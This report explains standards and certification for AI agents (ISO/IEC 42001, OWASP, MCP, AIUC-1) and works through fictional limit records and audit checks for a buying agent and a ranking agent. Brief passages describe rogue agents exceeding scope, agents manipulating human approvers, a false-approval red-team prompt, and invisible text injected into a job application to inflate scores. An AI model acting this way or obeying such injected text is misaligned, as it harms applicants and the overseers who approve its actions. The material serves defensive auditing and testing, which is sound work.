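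Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited body. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check whether it works in practice. They might read the shop's risk assessment for the refund agent and later ask for records showing that someone reviewed the agent's mistakes. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. Certification bodies have to follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which iTeh lists as covering audit time and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

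iTeh's *Information technology* shows that ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026. That does not make it a harmonised standard, so a certificate creates no presumption that an agent complies with the AI Act.

### The OWASP list of agent risks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released its list of the ten main risks for agents on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a response to generative AI's development from chatbots into agents that plan and act. Auth0, an identity software company, reproduces entries including "rogue agents", which depart from their intended scope, and cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through a network of agents.

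Another entry covers agents that exploit people's trust to get them to do something unsafe. This risk affects the points where a person approves an agent's actions. If a manager sees only the refund agent's summary of a claim, a persuasive summary may be enough to get a false claim approved. Showing the manager the order record as well would help.

OWASP's closest equivalent to a scope limit is the principle of "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as giving an agent only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Least agency goes further than least privilege, which restricts only access. For instance, a refund agent may need the payment tool but not the freedom to reopen old claims on its own initiative.

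The principle is a recommendation, and following it earns no certificate. The list has no audit procedure or criteria for evidence, as ai-era.pages.dev's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* points out. A supplier that advertises its agent as "OWASP compliant" is therefore giving its own opinion. The list is more useful for questioning suppliers, because a buyer can ask how they tested for each of the ten risks.

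### Human approval in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents connect to their tools, recommends but does not require human oversight of tool calls. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In technical specifications, "SHOULD" in capitals marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason. The same page uses "MUST" for certain data fields in every request, so software that omits them violates the specification. Software can, however, pay refunds without human oversight and not violate it.

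The page adds that the protocol does not mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same wording on both points.

Being able to deny a call is also weaker than an approval point, because the money could go out if nobody reacted in time.

The new revision does make real approval points easier to build. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removed sessions from the protocol and added another way for a tool to get missing information. A tool can now pause during a call and request a person's input, as TinyFish describes. When the refund agent requests $140, the payment tool could ask for a manager's confirmation. Once the manager agrees, the agent's software resends the original request with the answer attached.

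A repeated request could pay out the same refund twice, because MCP does not itself ensure that the request takes effect only once. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject duplicates.

MCP does not enforce a scope limit either. According to IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), authorisation is optional, and "roots" suggest which folders a tool should work in but do not confine it to them. A product's support for MCP is therefore little evidence that its access is limited. AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for agents, says that following such specifications does not prove legal compliance but can give auditors consistent records to examine.

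### Limits in the AIUC-1 standard

While NIST's overlay for agents is still only planned, AIUC-1 already has specific provisions on what agents may do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, launched this private standard in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the release of 15 July. Each requirement comes with a list of "control shoulds" and often a list of "control mays". These are the provisions closest to limits on an agent:

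| Limit | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (B006) | "prevent AI agents from performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges" | Requirement |
| Budget (D003) | "Enforcing rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use" | "Should" |
| Approval point (D003) | "Requiring human approval for sensitive tool operations" | "May" |
| Stopping rule (C009) | "mechanisms for users to pause, stop, or redirect system behavior" | Example of a "should", within an optional requirement |

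AIUC-1 is more explicit about budgets than the EU AI Act but does not specify an amount. AIUC's example of evidence for a refund agent refers to "rate or transaction limits", which suggests either might be enough. A shop that allowed 20 refunds an hour, each up to $100, would have a rate limit but could still lose $48,000 in a day.

Surprisingly, the stopping rule, C009, is optional. Other parts of the standard require plans for dealing with failures, but they mention the ability to freeze the system only as an example of what a plan might include. A certified agent could still lack a button for users to stop it, so a buyer should check whether the supplier chose to include C009.

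### An AIUC-1 certificate from application to renewal

Suppose the shop built its own refund agent and applies for an AIUC-1 certificate. It first has to define which agents the assessment covers. The auditor Schellman, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest ones. But the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that applicants have considerable discretion because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The shop could certify only its order-tracking agent and advertise the certificate beside its refund service.

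AIUC's staff next compare the shop's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard, and work with the shop to close any gaps. An auditor accredited by AIUC then assesses the controls. BSI, for example, offers this assessment through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. For the refund agent, these should show which tools it can call, which limits the payment software applies and what the agent has actually paid.

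AIUC itself tests the agent with thousands of prompts designed to make it take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its scope. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and claim that a manager has already approved a $900 refund. AIUC reviews the results and the auditor's findings, then decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman estimates that the process usually takes four to eight weeks, while *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, which has a certified agent, gives four to ten.

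The certificate is valid for 12 months, and the shop needs a new assessment to renew it. To keep the certificate during that time, the agent must undergo further tests at least every three months. An April 2026 copy of the standard, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, marks these tests as mandatory for tool calls.

An agent can change a lot in three months, and the shop might switch to a new model the day after a test. AIUC-1 requires the shop to name someone who approves such changes, but customers who rely on the certificate may not hear about them. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment when a financial institution changes, among other things, an agent's model, tools or transaction authority. A customer could require the same reassessment in its contract.

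### How contracts and insurance make a standard binding

A certification body writing for the Cloud Security Alliance says that customers, regulators and investors increasingly expect evidence based on frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) notes that AIUC-1 is voluntary. Like other voluntary texts, however, it can become binding through a contract.

The effect depends on what the company promises. Suppose the shop also handles refunds for a clothing brand. If it promises to hold a current AIUC-1 certificate, it breaches the contract when the certificate lapses, even if the agent works perfectly. If it promises to "follow AIUC-1", the brand may find it hard to insist on human approval for large refunds, because the standard makes that approval optional ("may"). It would again be safer for the contract to set specific limits, such as requiring the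 payment software to hold refunds above $100 for approval and to stop paying at $5,000 a day. If the agent exceeded those limits, the brand could claim compensation or end the contract, depending on the terms.

The contract should also identify which release of the standard applies. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and in early 2026 it merged two requirements into others and retired their numbers. A promise to follow "the current version" would let AIUC change the shop's duties without the shop's agreement.

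An insurance policy rarely forces a company to keep a limit, but the company may not be covered if it does not. An insurer can ask on the application form whether the agent has a transaction cap, make the cap a condition of the policy, or exclude payments above a certain amount. If a developer later removed the shop's $5,000 daily cap and the agent paid out $80,000 in wrong refunds overnight, the shop might have to bear the whole loss.

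Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally cannot rely on a breach of a risk-control term to refuse a claim if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. After a software fault, a shop that had failed to train one employee might succeed with that argument, but a shop that had removed the cap would not.

AIUC connects its standard to insurance by basing the policy on the outcome of the certification, according to agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, a site about insurance for agents, which gives the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as the first case. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, thinks underwriters will discipline companies faster than any framework document. No general law prevents the shop from running its refund agent uninsured, so Neely overstates the case by calling an uninsurable agent "an undeployable one". Neely's advice to ask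 what an insurer has excluded is more useful.

Deployers should ask the same about the insurance policies they already have. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. A shop can ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers an agent's mistaken payments.

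### Whether a certificate says much about an agent's behaviour

ISO/IEC 42001 targets a company's management system, not its agent's behaviour, as Zeltser notes. A company can therefore have an excellent management system and still run an agent that behaves badly. For example, its staff might assess the risks every quarter and record each decision, while the agent keeps giving customers the wrong refund deadline.

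An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that a particular agent will stay within its limits. Customers still have a reason to value it, because a good process plausibly makes errors more likely to be found and remains useful when the company replaces the agent.

AIUC-1 addresses the objection more directly because it includes tests of the agent. According to the same insurance site, these involve more than 5,000 simulated attacks. But an agent that passed 5,000 tests resembling its ordinary conversations could still have a true failure rate close to 0.06%, or about one failure a day at 2,000 conversations a day. That estimate is too low for attacks, because a real attacker can keep trying new methods until one works.

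Zeltser warns that documents alone, without tests, can satisfy some requirements in the standard's safety and society domains. A member of AIUC's consortium, writing in Resilient Cyber, criticises the safety domain as opaque and subjective.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while applicants choose their own auditors. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but only for agents it insures and only up to the amount it has to pay.

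In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association, launched a joint certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Involving an outside body may make the audits more rigorous, but the tests of the agent would still follow AIUC's standard.

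The best evidence would be a comparison of how often certified and uncertified agents cause losses, but neither AIUC's response nor Zeltser's article provides one. Until someone does, a buyer should treat an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence that an agent passed certain tests on certain dates, and ask for the latest quarterly results and the model version and tools they covered.

AIUC accepts that a supplier's certificate does not show that a customer has set up the agent properly. If the shop buys a certified agent and connects it to a payment tool that the audit did not cover, the certificate is no evidence that refunds will stay within the cap.

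## Writing and checking the limits for two agents

A deployer needs its own record of each agent's limits, whatever certificates its suppliers hold. Suppose a company with offices in Dublin, London and Singapore runs two agents, one that buys office supplies and one that ranks job applicants. The company and all the figures in its records and calculations are fictional.

The company built the buying agent itself. It bought the ranking agent from a software supplier that uses one of Anthropic's models. The supplier's contract requires the company to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Both agents are already in use in December 2026. Each has a one-page record that covers all three offices. Where the countries' rules differ, the company follows the strictest.

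### The buying agent's record

| Line | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read stock levels and the current price list. Order goods from four approved suppliers through the purchasing system. No services, email, web access or changes to suppliers' bank details. |
| Approval points | The local office manager approves any order above €500 and the first order of any new product. Without an answer, the order does not go out. |
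| Spending caps | €5,000 in any 24 hours and €25,000 a month, for all three offices together. |
| Step caps | 40 steps per run and 60 runs a day. |
| Stopping rules | Software switches off ordering at either spending cap, after three failed attempts at the same order, or if logging fails. Any office manager can also switch it off. Only the person in charge or the deputy can switch it on again. |
| Person in charge | The head of purchasing in Dublin, with a deputy in Singapore. |
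| Logs | Every request, approval, order, refusal and stop, with the versions of the model and the price list. The company keeps them for 24 months, and the agent cannot edit them. |

Software outside the model enforces the tool restrictions, approvals and caps. The purchasing system accepts an order only as a product number and a quantity of up to 50, in line with IMDA's suggestion that tools should require strict input formats. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent that invents a stock figure may then reorder far too much. The maximum quantity would block an order for 5,000 boxes of paper, but it would still allow an unnecessary order for 50.

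The restriction to goods also has a legal purpose. An agent that chose between freelance cleaners might be selecting people for work, which could make it high-risk under the employment category of the EU AI Act.

The head of purchasing is accountable for how the company uses the agent, and the IT department maintains it. PwC Singapore divides responsibility similarly for an agent that drafts reports. According to IMDA's case study, the "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, while other teams advise on risk, build the software and review the agent's drafts.

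### How much the buying agent could spend

Without a cap, the most the agent can spend on its own is the most it can spend per order, multiplied by the number of orders an hour and the hours before someone notices an error. The agent can order up to €500 of goods without approval and place 20 orders an hour. If nobody notices an error for three hours, it can spend €500 × 20 × 3 = €30,000.

The three hours are an assumption, and an optimistic one if the only person in charge works in Dublin. In winter, 9 a.m. in Singapore is 1 a.m. in Dublin. If an error began then and nobody noticed for eight hours, until 9 a.m. in Dublin, the agent could spend €80,000. The record therefore names a deputy in Singapore.

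A technically enforced cap of €5,000 a day reduces all these figures to €5,000. The agent would reach the cap with its tenth order, after about half an hour, whether or not anyone was awake. However, the cap works this well only if the company sets it up correctly:

- A cap that resets at midnight could let through €10,000, because an error late in the evening could use up one day's allowance and then the next. The record therefore counts any 24 hours.
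- Separate caps of €5,000 for the three offices would allow €15,000 in total.
- The system has to reserve the money before it sends an order. If it has counted €4,500 and two €500 orders arrive together, it might otherwise approve both and reach €5,500.

The daily cap does little against a small error that continues for weeks. Suppose the agent normally spends €900 a day and starts to order everything twice. It now spends €1,800 a day, well below the daily cap, and reaches the monthly cap on the fourteenth working day. By then, the company has spent about €12,500 on supplies it did not need. Someone who compared deliveries with stock levels every week would find the error sooner.

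IMDA advises organisations to decide whether they can accept the risk that remains after they set their limits. The company has to decide whether it can afford €5,000 of the wrong supplies after a sudden error, though it could probably return some of them. It also has to accept that a new office needing €8,000 of furniture in one day will have to order some of it by hand.

The company can calculate its exposure to model costs in the same way. Suppose each step, or turn, costs €0.05 on average, so an ordinary run of 12 steps costs €0.60. A run that gets stuck and takes ten steps a minute would take 1,800 steps in three hours and cost €90. The cap of 40 steps would stop that run at a cost of €2.

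A fault in the price list might affect every run. If the company starts 20 runs an hour and they all get stuck, it will have started 60 after three hours. Without a step cap, they would have cost about €2,700 by then, because the average run would have lasted about an hour and a half. With the cap, they would cost at most 60 × €2 = €120.

The record also allows only 60 runs a day, which keeps the cost at €120 even if nobody notices the fault all day. The uncapped figures are probably too low, since later steps usually cost more as the model rereads more and more text. Even so, the company could lose much more from the agent's purchases than from its model costs.

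### The ranking agent's record

| Line | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read the job requirements and the applications for one vacancy. Write a score and reasons into the recruitment system. No names, photographs, videos, email or web access, and no memory of earlier vacancies. |
| Approval points | A recruiter reads each application before shortlisting or rejecting the applicant. The hiring manager makes the final choice. |
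| Spending caps | €300 a month for model costs. The agent has no payment tool. |
| Step caps | 15 steps per application and 100 applications per batch. A recruiter has to release the next batch. |
| Stopping rules | Software stops the agent if logging fails. Any recruiter can stop it. The person in charge suspends it on any sign of discrimination, and always if one sex reaches the top fifth of the rankings less than 80% as often as the other in a month. |
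| Person in charge | The head of recruitment in London, with deputies in Dublin and Singapore. |
| Logs | Each score with its reasons, the model version, the recruiter's decision and any stop. The company keeps them for 12 months and can obtain the supplier's own logs on request. |

Workday, a business software company, uses a Recruiter Agent in its own human resources work and sets similar limits on it. According to IMDA's case study, Workday tells users in a factsheet that the agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions. The agent's recommendations come with the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties. A recruiter can check a reason such as "no management experience" against the application, which would not be possible with only a score.

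The agent has no access to photographs or videos because it does not need them to compare an applicant's experience with the job. This limit also helps the company avoid breaching the AI Act's prohibitions on inferring emotions in the workplace and on using biometric data, such as faces, to infer race, religion or sexual orientation. A cautious employer should assume that the ban on inferring emotions covers job interviews. Removing names and photographs will not remove all bias, since a school or a gap in employment can still reveal a good deal about an applicant.

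The agent's errors cost the company little money directly, so it makes more sense to count the people they affect. If the agent ranked 400 applications a day and someone reviewed its work every five days, a fault could affect 2,000 applicants before the review. With the pause after each batch, it could affect 100, if the recruiter notices the fault. The company can correct a wrong ranking until someone acts on it, so the agent has no way to send rejections.

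Reading 100 applications at three minutes each takes a recruiter five hours. The agent therefore saves less time than the company may have hoped, and mainly helps recruiters decide which applications to read first. If recruiters stopped reading the lowest-ranked applications, the agent would in effect be rejecting those applicants.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the top fifth contains 24 men and 16 women. Women reach it 67% as often as men, which is below the 80% threshold, so the head of recruitment suspends the agent and investigates. The difference does not prove discrimination, because it may be due to chance or to differences in experience. To run this check, the company needs a separate record of applicants' sex that the agent cannot see.

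### The source of each limit

Many lines in the two records have more than one source. The last column assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the ranking agent from the earliest possible date.

| Line | Buying agent | Ranking agent until 1 December 2027 | Ranking agent from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Advice: IMDA and the NCSC on minimum access | Law in force: data minimisation under the EU and UK GDPR. Law not yet applicable: the AI Act's duty to follow the instructions for use | Law in force: both duties |
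| Approval points | Advice: IMDA on approving payments. Own choice: the €500 threshold | Law in force: EU and UK rules on automated decisions. Contract term: human review under Anthropic's policy. Law not yet applicable: the AI Act on human oversight | Law in force: both sets of rules. Contract term: unchanged |
| Spending caps | Own choice | Own choice | Own choice, unless the instructions set a cap |
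| Step caps | Advice: IMDA on limiting tool calls. Own choice: the numbers | Own choice | Own choice, unless the instructions set a cap |
| Stopping rules | Advice: IMDA and the NCSC on shutdown. Own choice: the triggers | Advice: as for the buying agent. Own choice: the 80% threshold. Law not yet applicable: the AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system | Law in force: the duty to suspend. Own choice: the 80% threshold |
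| Person in charge | Law in force: the AI Act on AI literacy. Advice: the NCSC on naming a person | Law in force and advice: as for the buying agent. Law not yet applicable: the AI Act on overseers' competence, training and authority | Law in force: both AI Act duties |
| Logs | Advice: IMDA on what to record. Own choice: 24 months | Law in force: the GDPR's limit on keeping personal data. Contract term: access to the supplier's logs. Law not yet applicable: at least six months under the AI Act | Law in force: both rules. Contract term: unchanged |

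From 2 December 2027, the AI Act can add legal duties to five of the ranking agent's seven lines, but the spending and step caps remain the company's choice. The buying agent's column stays the same unless the company gives that agent a high-risk use.

The ranking agent is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the exemptions for minor tasks do not apply because the agent profiles people.

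However, the last column may not apply immediately, because Article 111 exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the amended article moves the cut-off for existing systems from 2 August 2026 to the date the high-risk rules start to apply. For a recruitment agent, that is 2 December 2027.

The company would be unwise to rely on this exemption for long, since a new model in January 2028 might end it. It should ask for a contract term that requires the supplier to give notice of model changes, and prepare for the last column anyway. IMDA lists new legal requirements as a reason to review an agent, so the company can schedule that review now.

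The AI Act also covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so it would apply to recruiters in Singapore who used the system to rank applicants for a job in Dublin. EU countries may keep or introduce laws that protect workers more than the Act does, and may encourage collective agreements that do the same, so the Dublin office also needs to check Irish law.

The table omits the joint statement by the DRCF's four regulators because that statement concerns personal agents. UK data protection law still applies to the ranking agent.

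### Checks an auditor would run

An auditor should test a copy of each agent with fictitious suppliers and applicants, then confirm that the live version has the same settings. The auditor should check the results of each test in the purchasing or recruitment system rather than rely on the agent's report of what it did.

| Check | What the auditor does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Uses the buying agent's credentials to send an order for an unapproved supplier | The purchasing system accepts the order |
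| Spending cap | Places ten orders of €500 and then an eleventh | The total exceeds €5,000, or ordering stays switched on |
| Step cap | Asks for a product that does not exist | The run reaches step 41, or software keeps restarting it |
| Halt in mid-task | Stops the buying agent after it has sent an order but before the supplier confirms it | Waiting orders still go out, or the agent repeats the order after a restart |
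| Unanswered approval | Requests a €600 order and tells the manager not to reply | The order goes out |
| Person in charge | Calls the deputy at 10 a.m. in Singapore and asks for a stop | Nobody answers, or the deputy needs permission from Dublin |
| Hidden instruction | Submits an application with invisible text that asks for the highest score | The application rises in the ranking |
| Paired applications | Submits two applications that differ only in a period of parental leave | One consistently receives a lower score |
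| Human review | Puts an obviously unsuitable fictitious applicant at the top of a ranking | A recruiter shortlists the applicant |
| Logs | Picks one order and one applicant and reconstructs what happened | The logs do not show who approved the decision or which model the agent used |

In the first check, sending an order for an unapproved supplier directly to the purchasing system tests whether the system blocks it. Asking the agent to place the order is not enough, because the model may decline, and the auditor would then learn only how the model behaved that day.

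The auditor should still try to persuade the agent, because the attempt may reveal a route that nobody thought to block. When Knovel Engineering tested City Developments Limited's agents, it gave them partly correct versions of their own instructions and tool calls to see whether they would fill in the missing parts. The auditor could use the same method to look for tools that the company hasn't recorded.

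For the spending cap, the auditor should repeat the test with €500 remaining and two orders sent at the same time, because a cap that passes the simple test can still fail this one. The auditor should also place orders from all three offices, and both before and after midnight.

Stopping an agent mid-task can also leave incomplete results that look complete. Suppose the auditor stops the ranking agent after 60 of 100 applications. If the recruitment system displays the 60 ranked applicants with no warning, a recruiter may fill the vacancy without seeing the other 40. The test succeeds only if the system marks the ranking as incomplete and still lists everyone who applied.

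Checks on software limits need few repetitions, but the auditor should run them again after any change to the tools or settings. Checks on the model's judgement need many more because its scores can vary between runs. If the same application receives 71 points in one run and 74 in the next, a three-point difference between two paired applications could be due to that variation alone. The auditor might test 50 pairs, run each several times, and look for a difference that consistently favours the same side.

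Checking real rankings for ethnic bias is harder, because the company needs sensitive data about its applicants. The amended AI Act allows deployers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. Deployers must not let other parties see it, so the company's own staff would probably have to compare the rankings and give an outside auditor only the totals. Paired applications from fictitious people avoid this problem, so the auditor should start with them.
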